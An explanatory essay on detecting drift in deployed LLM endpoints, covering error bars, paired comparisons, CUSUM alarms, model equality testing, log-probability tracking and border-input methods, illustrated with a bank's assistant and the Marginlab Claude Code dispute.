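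The formula fails when every reply passes, because it gives a standard error of zero even if the true pass rate is below 100 per cent. A test with a true pass rate of 74 per cent, for example, will pass ten times in a row about once in twenty attempts. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. For 136 passes out of 136, it runs from 97.3 to 100 per cent.

With a whole suite, the bank can spend its money on more questions or on more replies to each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Some comes from the choice of questions, since another hundred questions might have been easier or harder. The rest comes from chance in the replies. If *V* is the variance in difficulty between questions, *σ*² the average variance of the replies to a single question, and *K* the number of replies to each of *n* questions,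 then:

standard error = √((*V* + *σ*²/*K*)/*n*)

Asking the same questions again reduces only the *σ*² part. In Miller's example, the questions' true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, which makes *V* 1/12 and *σ*² 1/6. A suite of 100 such questions has a standard error of 5.0 points with one reply per question and 3.5 points with four. Spreading the same 400 replies over 400 different questions would reduce it to 2.5 points.

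Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because the tester would then be measuring a system that customers don't use. Lowering it can also make the score less precise. In the same example, with only a true and a false answer available, each question either always passes or always fails at temperature 0. This removes the noise in the replies but triples *V* to 1/4, so a suite of 100 questions is back at a standard error of 5.0 points, however often the tester repeats it. If an endpoint returns next-token probabilities, the tester can read off the chance of a correct one-token answer without sampling.

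### Right once and right every time

A pass rate of 97 per cent could mean that a model always fails three questions in a hundred, or that it fails each question occasionally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how common each kind of failure is. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with four versions of one task. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

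The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 replies in a family right, four for each of its four versions. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try score of 97.8 per cent. If each reply had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Astra got all 16 right 92.4 per cent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Its chance of answering one prompt correctly four times running was 97.5 per cent, barely below its single-try score. The weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 74.8 per cent on a single try but only 60.9 per cent on four in a row, so many of its mistakes were on prompts that it sometimes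 got right. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

For monitoring, the occasional failures are the troublesome ones: a test that fails one time in five will keep flipping while nothing changes.

The benchmark's scores are not error rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had already got wrong. In addition, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, and the bank's assistant never has to read pictures. The strict measure also magnifies rare events. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

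Strictness is useful for detecting some kinds of drift, though. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from the highest setting to a low one, the family score fell from 67.6 to 35.3 per cent, while the chance of at least one right answer among the 16 stayed close to 100 per cent. Retrying each failed test until it passed would hide such a change.

### Questions that pass and fail together

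The formula for the standard error assumes that the replies are independent. Replies to five wordings of the transfer-fee question are not independent, because a search that fetches the wrong schedule will probably make all five wrong. Statisticians call such a group of replies a cluster.

Ignoring clusters makes a result look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one set of DROP results, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, which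 means the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Clustering multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the size of each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between its members, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Suppose the bank has 20 questions in five wordings each and a pass rate of 90 per cent. The standard error is 3.0 points if all 100 replies are independent, 4.0 if the correlation is 0.2, and 6.7 if the wordings of each question always agree, the same as for 20 independent replies.

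In the twelve best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the correlation within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. When one of these models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. But their versions differ in more than wording. Some change the names or the layout of a picture, and some have a different correct answer. Answers to plain rewordings of a single question, like the bank's, are likely to be more strongly correlated.

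The safest method is to average all the replies to each question, across wordings and repeats, into a single score. The standard error then comes from the spread of the bank's 20 scores.

### Comparing the same tests in pairs

When two runs use the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two results for each question, and then the standard error of those differences. A hard question is hard on both dates, so its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. Calculating a standard error for each run and combining them as √(SE₁² + SE₂²) throws away this information.

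Suppose the bank asks 200 independent questions once in May and once in June. In all three cases below, 180 pass in May.

| | Pass, then fail | Fail, then pass | Pass rate in June | Standard error of the change | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flips | 12 | 2 | 85% | 1.8 points | −2.7 |
| Many flips | 25 | 15 | 85% | 3.1 points | −1.6 |
| Equal pass rates | 18 | 18 | 90% | 3.0 points | 0 |

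The last column shows the z-score, which by convention is statistically significant if it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. The first two cases have the same five-point fall, but only the first is good evidence of drift. Chance alone would rarely make 12 of 14 flips go for the worse, but it could plausibly split 40 flips 25 to 15. Without pairing, both cases would give a z-score of −1.5, and the bank would miss the drift in the first.

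In the third case the pass rate is 90 per cent in both months, although 36 of the 200 tests have changed their result. The assistant itself may not have changed. If it has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, about 18 per cent of the results, or 36, will differ between the two months by chance. But if most of the bank's tests always pass or always fail, an unchanged assistant might produce only six changes, and 36 would show that the assistant had lost some abilities and gained others.

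The bank can find out which by counting the flips in a null test. If it has stored ten runs of the baseline, it can compare all 45 pairs and see how much the count varies. The runs have to cover the same range of hours as a real comparison, because two runs ten minutes apart won't show any effect of server load. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also checked how often a version disagreed with itself. The rates were 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, or about six and 14 flips in a suite of 200.

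### Four measures of drift

The change in pass rate is the simplest measure and the easiest to explain to a manager, but gains cancel losses. The share of tests that flipped between pass and fail counts both. If the bank repeats each test, it can also calculate the mean absolute change, which is the average size of the change in each test's pass rate, whether up or down. It can weight failures by severity too, so that a leaked balance counts for more than badly formed JSON.

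Suppose the bank runs its five original tests ten times in May and ten times in June, and has assigned each a severity beforehand.

| Test | Passes in May | Passes in June | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Fee | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Format | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Privacy | 10 | 8 | 50 |
| Missing fact | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | |

The pass rate is 90 per cent in both May and June. When the bank pairs every May run with every June run, an average of 19 per cent of the tests flip, compared with 17 per cent when it pairs the May runs with one another. The mean absolute change is 16 points, whereas chance alone would produce about 7. This measure gives some evidence of a change that barely shows in the flip rate, because averaging ten replies removes some of the noise before the comparison.

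The severity-weighted failure rate is the total weight of the failed tests divided by the total weight of all the tests. It rises from 2.1 to 18.5 per cent, almost entirely because of two privacy failures. The size of that rise depends on the weight of 50 given to each privacy failure, which is a judgement, so the bank has to choose the weights before it sees any results. Two failures in ten, after none in ten, are weak statistical evidence that the assistant has changed, but the bank doesn't need a significance test before investigating a leaked balance.

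For routine monitoring, the paired change in pass rate is probably the best headline figure because its noise is the easiest to calculate. Someone should also read the replies behind the flips, starting with the most severe flips. A rising mean absolute change with a steady pass rate suggests that the system has changed in ways that balance out.

### The smallest drift a suite can detect

If a comparison finds no significant change, the assistant may be stable or the suite may be too small to detect a change. The minimum detectable drift helps to tell which. It depends on the chosen risk of a false alarm, usually 5 per cent, and the chosen chance of detecting a real change, usually 80 per cent.

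The first choice means that the bank raises an alarm only when the measured change exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Now suppose the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The measured change will fall short of that figure half the time and exceed it half the time, so the bank will miss half of all such changes. To catch 80 per cent of them, the true change has to lie further out. Eighty per cent of a bell curve is above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so:

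minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error comes from the null test. If nothing has changed, each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between two runs, and the variance of that contribution is *f*, the share of questions that flip. For *n* independent questions asked once in each run, the standard error of the change is therefore √(*f*/*n*).

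| Independent questions | Minimum detectable drift if 18% flip by chance | If 6% flip by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 400 | 5.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,600 | 3.0 points | 1.7 points |

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Fisher's suite of 28 scenarios would have a minimum detectable drift of about 22 points if 18 per cent of them flipped by chance. A suite of that size can detect a broken document search, but it would not detect a gradual decline until the decline had become large.

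Repeating the same questions can partly substitute for adding new ones. If an update makes every answer slightly less reliable, four replies to each of 100 questions reveal it about as well as single replies to 400. If the update instead makes the model fail 2 per cent of all questions every time, a suite of 100 will contain two of those questions on average, but has a 13 per cent chance of containing none, in which case no amount of repetition will reveal the fault.

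### Marginlab's alarm about Claude Code

These calculations were central to a public dispute in January 2026. Marginlab, a company independent of the AI developers, runs a daily check on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Late that month, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out that Marginlab's tracker showed a statistically significant fall in the pass rate over the past month, from a baseline of 58 per cent to 54 per cent over 655 runs.

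In the discussion, which frontpage reproduces, one commenter objected that Marginlab seemed to have allowed for uncertainty in only one of the two figures it was comparing. The objection matters a great deal here. If the baseline is exactly 58 per cent, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 points, and a fall of 4 points gives a z-score of about 2.1, which is just significant. But the baseline was itself a measurement. If it came from an equally large sample, the standard error of the difference is

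√(0.58 × 0.42/655 + 0.54 × 0.46/655) = 2.7 points

The z-score is then about 1.5. An unchanged system would show a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

Neither calculation accounts for the tasks being the same every day. At 50 tasks a day, 655 runs amount to about 13 attempts at each task. In a before-and-after comparison, the differences in difficulty between tasks cancel, so the real noise is smaller than either formula assumes. If the tasks' pass rates were spread as evenly as in Miller's example, the z-score would rise from 1.5 to about 1.8, which is still not significant. Using the results for each task would be more reliable than assuming how the pass rates are spread. A broader claim that Claude Code had become worse at programming in general would be harder to support, because it would rest on only 50 separate tasks. Some of those tasks may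 have been flawed, given what OpenAI later found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

Another commenter asked why the tracker's graph began on 8 January, and whether that had been an unusually good day. If someone picks a high point as the baseline, later results will tend to fall below it even if nothing has changed. A third commenter offered the innocent explanation that Marginlab started testing then.

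A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, Thariq, replied that a fault had entered the product's harness on 26 January and that the company had rolled it back on the 28th. The harness is the program that gives the model its instructions and tools, so the fault was in the product layer. Thariq didn't say how much harm it had done. A fall of 4 points over 655 runs means about 26 lost passes. If they all occurred during those three days, which at 50 tasks a day is 150 runs, the pass rate must have dropped to about 40 per cent. Either the fault was that serious or something else contributed, quite possibly chance. Some users also said that the trouble had begun before the 26th. So the alarm may have coincided with a real fault without being good evidence of it.

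Thariq added that Anthropic has internal tests for such declines but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for many tasks. The company has since written new tests for this fault.

Marginlab's design was unlikely to detect a fall of 4 points. With 655 runs in each period, the minimum detectable drift is 7.7 points, and a true fall of 4 would trigger an alarm less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 2,400 runs in each period, or seven weeks at 50 a day. A co-creator of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If those runs were independent, the minimum detectable drift between two single days would be 3.6 to 5.1 points, at 30 to 60 times the daily cost.

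*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds that the tracker used later, for a newer model. To count as significant, a change had to exceed 13.8 points over 50 cases, 4.8 over 350 or 2.3 over 1,400. The last two illustrate the square-root rule, since four times the cases gave about half the threshold. The figure for 50 cases is almost exactly 1.96 standard errors of a single day's pass rate, which suggests that Marginlab treated the baseline as exact. This makes little difference to a daily check, because the noise in 50 runs is much larger than any error in a baseline drawn from many hundreds. It matters more for the monthly figure, over 1,400 cases, where the two samples may be similar in size. These thresholds are for raising an alarm, and drift would have to be about 20 points for a single day's run to catch it 80 per cent of the time.

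### Looking every day

Running a tracker daily also makes false alarms likely. Each test at the 5 per cent level has a 95 per cent chance of raising no alarm when nothing has changed. The chance that thirty independent tests all raise no alarm is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent, so an unchanged system will set off at least one alarm in 79 per cent of months. Even if the bank ignores apparent improvements and counts only falls, the figure is 53 per cent. These figures assume independence, but daily tests that share a baseline are not quite independent. If the baseline was too high by luck, the system will look slightly worse than it is on every later day.

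The bank could require stronger evidence each day. Dividing the 5 per cent over 30 tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors, which keeps false alarms rare but misses more real changes. Judging each day separately also ignores the fact that eight slightly bad days in a row are stronger evidence of a change than one.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up daily shortfalls in the pass rate. Each day the tester subtracts the new pass rate and a small allowance from the baseline, then adds the result to a running total. The tester resets the total to zero if it drops below zero, and raises an alarm if it passes a limit. The allowance is commonly half of one day's standard error, and the limit is commonly five standard errors.

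For a baseline of 58 per cent and 50 tests a day, the standard error is 7.0 points, which makes the allowance 3.5 and the limit 35:

```
baseline = 58
allowance = 3.5
limit = 35
total = 0

for rate in daily_pass_rates:
    total = max(0, total + baseline - rate - allowance)
    if total > limit:
        raise_alarm()
        total = 0
```

Here is how the total grows over nine invented days:

| Day | Pass rate | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
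|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 48% | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 52% | 2.5 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 46% | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| 7 | 50% | 4.5 | 27.0 |
| 8 | 48% | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| 9 | 50% | 4.5 | 38.0: alarm |

A daily test at the 5 per cent level would never have raised an alarm, because it does so only when the pass rate is 44 per cent or lower.

With these settings, CUSUM raises a false alarm on an unchanged system about once in 930 days on average, compared with about once in 40 days for a daily test that counts only falls. But if the true pass rate drops by 7 points, CUSUM takes about ten days on average to raise the alarm, while the daily test takes about six. CUSUM takes about 38 days to detect a drop of 3.5 points, which is close to the one that Marginlab reported. A larger daily suite shortens the wait because it reduces the standard error, so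 the same drop spans more standard errors.

CUSUM is more sensitive than a daily test to a mistake in the baseline, because the same error enters the total every day. If the true pass rate has always been 54.5 per cent but the bank recorded a baseline of 58, the alarm will sound within a few weeks although nothing has changed. The bank therefore needs a baseline from many more runs than it makes in a day. When an alarm does sound, the bank should run the suite again on fresh samples before reporting that the model has got worse, because bad luck in the earlier results may have helped trigger the alarm.

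## Detecting a change without knowing the right answer

In May the bank's assistant answers the fee question with "The fee is $25" nine times in ten and "It costs $25" the tenth time. In June it uses the two wordings equally often. Every reply is right, so the pass rate is 100 per cent in both months, however often the bank repeats the test. To detect this change, the bank has to compare May's replies with June's instead of with an answer key. In statistical terms, it is comparing two output distributions, each of which gives the probability of every reply the system could give to a prompt.

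An update to a model's weights can change the wording of many replies before it makes any answer wrong, so changes in wording are worth detecting even though they do no harm by themselves.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of replies from the endpoint under test with a sample from a reference. The reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date, or a copy of an open-weight model that the tester runs. If the two distributions are the same, a reply from one sample will on average resemble a reply from the other as closely as it resembles the rest of its own sample. The distance between the distributions is therefore

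distance = similarity within sample 1 + similarity within sample 2 − 2 × similarity between the samples

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. For the bank's two wordings, let the similarity be 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. Two May replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two June replies with probability 0.5, and a May reply and a June reply also with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, whereas it would be zero if nothing had changed.

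The measure of similarity determines what the test can detect. Suppose two replies count as similar only when both pass a known-answer test. If the pass rates are *p* and *q*, the distance is *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*p* − *q*)², the square of the change in the pass rate. An ordinary known-answer comparison is therefore a special case of equality testing. It is coarse because it gives a distance of zero for the bank's two wordings. Exact matching is too strict, since long replies almost never repeat word for word and a small sample may contain no matches. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token.

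A measured distance can exceed zero by chance, and a permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. The tester pools the two samples, splits the replies at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. After, say, 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a distance at least as large as the original. This test can replace a null test and needs no extra replies.

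In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting that someone had stored a model at lower precision or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It also detected further training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This supports Kaplan's warning that a change in the weights can show up in unrelated tasks.

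Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up if the tester repeats it every hour.

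### Log-probability tracking

A reply shows which tokens the software picked but not how probable the alternatives were. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between five and twenty. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a certainty and about −0.69 for an even chance.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes with very short requests:

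1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Collect *N* such responses as a baseline and *N* more at a later time. *N* was ten in the main experiment.
3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response omits one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing value cannot be higher.
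4. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
5. Calculate *S*, the average size of the differences between the two sets of averages.
6. Shuffle the 2*N* responses between the samples many times to find how often chance alone gives an *S* at least as large.

With *n* tokens on the list, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ as the averages for token *i* in the two samples, the statistic is

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|)/*n*

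Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average in May | Average in June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 (60.7%) | −0.55 (57.7%) | 0.05 |
| B | −1.20 (30.1%) | −1.10 (33.3%) | 0.10 |
| C | −2.80 (6.1%) | −2.95 (5.2%) | 0.15 |

*S* is 0.10. The permutation test is still necessary because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, for the same reasons that replies vary at temperature 0, but this noise is often small. A tester who could see only the sampled tokens would have to detect a fall in A's share from 60.7 to 57.7 per cent, and would need more than 4,000 replies in each sample to have an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

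### A comparison with 100 algebra questions

To find out how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are trained further on between one and 512 conversations. Others have a fraction of their weights removed, from about a thousandth upwards, or have random noise added to their weights. The researchers used five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 altered copies.

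One competing method was a known-answer suite of 100 multiple-choice abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Each sample contained ten replies to each question, and the measure of drift was the mean absolute change in the questions' pass rates. The other competing method was Model Equality Testing.

The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered copy scores higher than a comparison between two samples from the unaltered model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

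| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for getting one reply from GPT-4.1 to each prompt every hour, so collecting ten replies per prompt takes ten hours.

The intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap heavily, so the overall scores are weak evidence that tracking is more accurate. The difference in cost, a factor of about 2,400, is clear. Tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest changes, with an AUC of at least 0.9 even when a model had lost only a thousandth of its weights. The algebra questions reached that level only when about a sixteenth of the weights had been removed, and equality testing only when half had. All three methods had trouble detecting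 changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model through a small set of extra parameters. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

DailyBench, Jacob Phillips's attempt at continuous benchmarking, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A bank could easily afford that for one assistant, but at the same rate per model, monitoring the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues went on to track would cost about $69,000 a year. At the GPT-4.1 rate, it would cost about $26.

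### Monitoring 189 endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, the researchers sent "x" every hour to endpoints from ten providers and collected over 1.7 million responses. They had no record of when the models had changed, so they set a strict threshold. For each endpoint, they compared one day's 24 responses with the next day's. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. With this threshold, they must have missed many changes as small as those in TinyChange.

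They still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Observation time across all the endpoints they watched totaled 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years across 19 endpoints. The average rate would have produced about six, so this is probably not luck. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. A provider can alter its own copy of an open-weight model or the software that runs it, so public weights don't guarantee that the model a customer uses will stay the same.

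The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed what had happened in any particular case, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

The method also works only if the provider returns log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 (23 per cent) returned them. A developers' forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an OpenAI error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Providers can also obstruct the method, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached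 through OpenRouter, which rules out one-token requests there.

### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity using the output tokens alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token of the reply.

A near-tie is useful because of how temperature works. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit. At temperature *T*, the odds between tokens A and B depend on the gap between their logits:

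probability of A ÷ probability of B = e^(gap/*T*)

At a temperature of 0.01, the formula magnifies the gap a hundredfold. Suppose an update moves the gap by 0.02 in A's favour:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B tied | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 88.1% |
| A ahead by 2 | 88.1% → 88.3% | nearly 100% → nearly 100% |

The figures are A's probability before and after the update. If A starts out tied and the temperature is low, a few dozen replies will reveal the change. If A is ahead by 2, its odds at that temperature are e²⁰⁰ to 1, and no practical number of replies would reveal a shift of 0.02 in either direction.

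Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general. They measure how detectable a small change is by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the shift in the output probabilities with the randomness of sampling. If only two tokens matter, their formula simplifies to

SNR² = (*d*/*T*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *d* is the change in the gap and *p* is A's probability. When the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4 however low the temperature is, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. When A leads by a gap *g*, *p*(1 − *p*) is roughly e^(−*g*/*T*). This shrinks far faster than 1/*T*² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. The only changes that escape detection at a tie are those that move the tied tokens' logits by the same amount, and almost no changes to the weights do exactly that.

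A known-answer test will therefore miss most small changes if the model answers it confidently. If the bank's assistant very strongly favors "391", the arithmetic test will keep passing until an update is large enough to change the answer. This suits a test of correctness, which would be a nuisance if it flipped whenever the provider adjusted something. But a long run of passes on easy questions is poor evidence that the model has stayed the same. The algebra questions may have worked as well as they did on TinyChange because models that small are unsure of many of the answers. A stronger model would answer more of them confidently, so the same suite would detect fewer changes.

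### How B3IT finds and uses them

The method built on border inputs is called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). The tester sends many one-token prompts to the endpoint, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three tries miss an evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time. Extra tries would catch more of these prompts but would mostly be wasted on prompts that have no tie. Three tries per prompt need the fewest requests for each border input found, unless more than 75 per cent of the candidates are border inputs.

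Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding creates them, and noise in the serving layer breaks them one way or the other.

The tester then records 50 baseline replies to each of five border inputs. Each later check takes only three replies per input. An update usually breaks the tie between two tokens, so the model returns the same token every time. Without an update, an evenly tied input will still produce three identical replies by chance in a quarter of checks, but all five inputs will do so in only one check in 1,024.

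On a version of TinyChange with nine models and some even smaller changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. The algebra questions were worse than equality testing at detecting fine-tuning in this experiment but better in the earlier comparison, so the ranking of the two depends on the models, changes and settings.

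Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. After trying 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73 per cent of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts the figure was 76 per cent, or 78 per cent when they included endpoints that have to generate some reasoning first. They left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these figures are weak evidence about the most expensive models.

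A separate trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may be connected with a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no known explanation.

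A border input that works on one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work on another, so after a real change the tester may have to search for new ones before monitoring can resume.

### Endpoints with a fixed temperature

Border inputs need a low temperature, and many recent models don't allow one. Some return an error, but Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. This is more likely to mislead a tester, because a request for temperature 0 appears to succeed while the replies are still sampled as usual. Many prompts would then give more than one answer and look like border inputs even though they aren't especially sensitive.

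Some methods work at ordinary temperatures by asking questions that have no right answer. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have stable preferences among such options, and these preferences differ between models. The test was designed to catch relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and may secretly substitute a cheaper one. It collects 50 replies to each of five questions and compares the counts with 1,000 stored replies per question from the real model. In trials with 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it distinguished nearly all the substitutes from the real model. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they calculated. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collected similar one-token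 preferences from 165 models for under $35. With the full set of questions, its test could be tuned to wrongly accept 7.3 per cent of impostors and wrongly reject 7.3 per cent of genuine models.

Factual questions can do the same job if the tester chooses them for their difficulty. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, recorded a model's answers to numerical questions and later checked whether an endpoint still gave them, whether or not they were true. In effect, the answer key is whatever the model said before. They compared three levels of difficulty across four models:

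| Facts | Model repeats its own answer | Other models give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Reliably | 78–96% |
| At the edge of its knowledge | 84–93% | 44–79% |
| Too obscure | 39–45% | Less often, but hard to tell from the model's own inconsistency |

Questions about common facts hardly distinguish one model from another, just as questions a model answers confidently hardly reveal a small update. Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge work best, including those it reliably gets wrong. Using such questions, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 cases where a model had been replaced with one in the same price range or cheaper, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. But replacing a model is a much larger change than a step of fine-tuning, and these trials do not show that the method would detect a minor update.

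### What an alarm leaves open

A change alarm does not identify the cause. Miao and colleagues ran their test on unchanged models with altered settings. When they told DeepSeek Flash to reply in lower case or as JSON, the test raised an alarm in at least 99 per cent of audits. Some supposedly minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, also caused frequent alarms on some models. Fang and colleagues' factual questions produced no false alarms in 30 trials under varied settings, presumably because a change of style does not alter a numerical answer.

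Sometimes the provider can explain what caused a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence of change over successive rounds. In December 2025 it flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier, but nothing suggests that anyone had changed the weights.

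An alarm also does not show whether the change matters. In the field study of 189 endpoints, one alarm came from a model hosted by Chutes. The names of the top tokens had changed, but their probabilities had stayed the same. The cause was probably a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text, which a customer might never have noticed.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether answers have become worse. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between the two endpoints in each pair with the difference in their accuracy. Distance explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in those differences. Some endpoints were far apart but scored almost the same, often because both were nearly always wrong and made different mistakes. Distance also doesn't show whether answers got better or worse, so an update that improves every answer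 could set off the same alarm as a harmful one.

The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that nothing has changed. A one-token check cannot detect a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens replies at busy times. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and return stored results. Most importantly for the bank, a request sent straight to the provider's endpoint bypasses the product layer, so it would not detect that the document search had begun to fetch last year's fee schedule.

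### A cheap alarm followed by the full suite

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running log-probability tracking often and using its alarms to start more thorough tests. The bank runs this cheap check every hour. When an alarm goes off, the bank runs its known-answer suite, which can show whether the answers are still right. It collects several replies to each question, compares the results with the baseline question by question, and reads the replies to any question whose result flipped. The bank should also run the suite on a regular schedule, because the alarm cannot detect some changes.

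Combining an hourly alarm with a weekly test suite costs far less than asking every test question hourly. At the prices in the TinyChange comparison, ten replies to each of the 100 algebra questions cost about 38 cents. Running that suite once a week and again after each alarm (an average endpoint produced 0.86 in a year) would cost about $20 a year. The hourly alarm would add 14 cents. Asking each question once an hour costs $332 a year.

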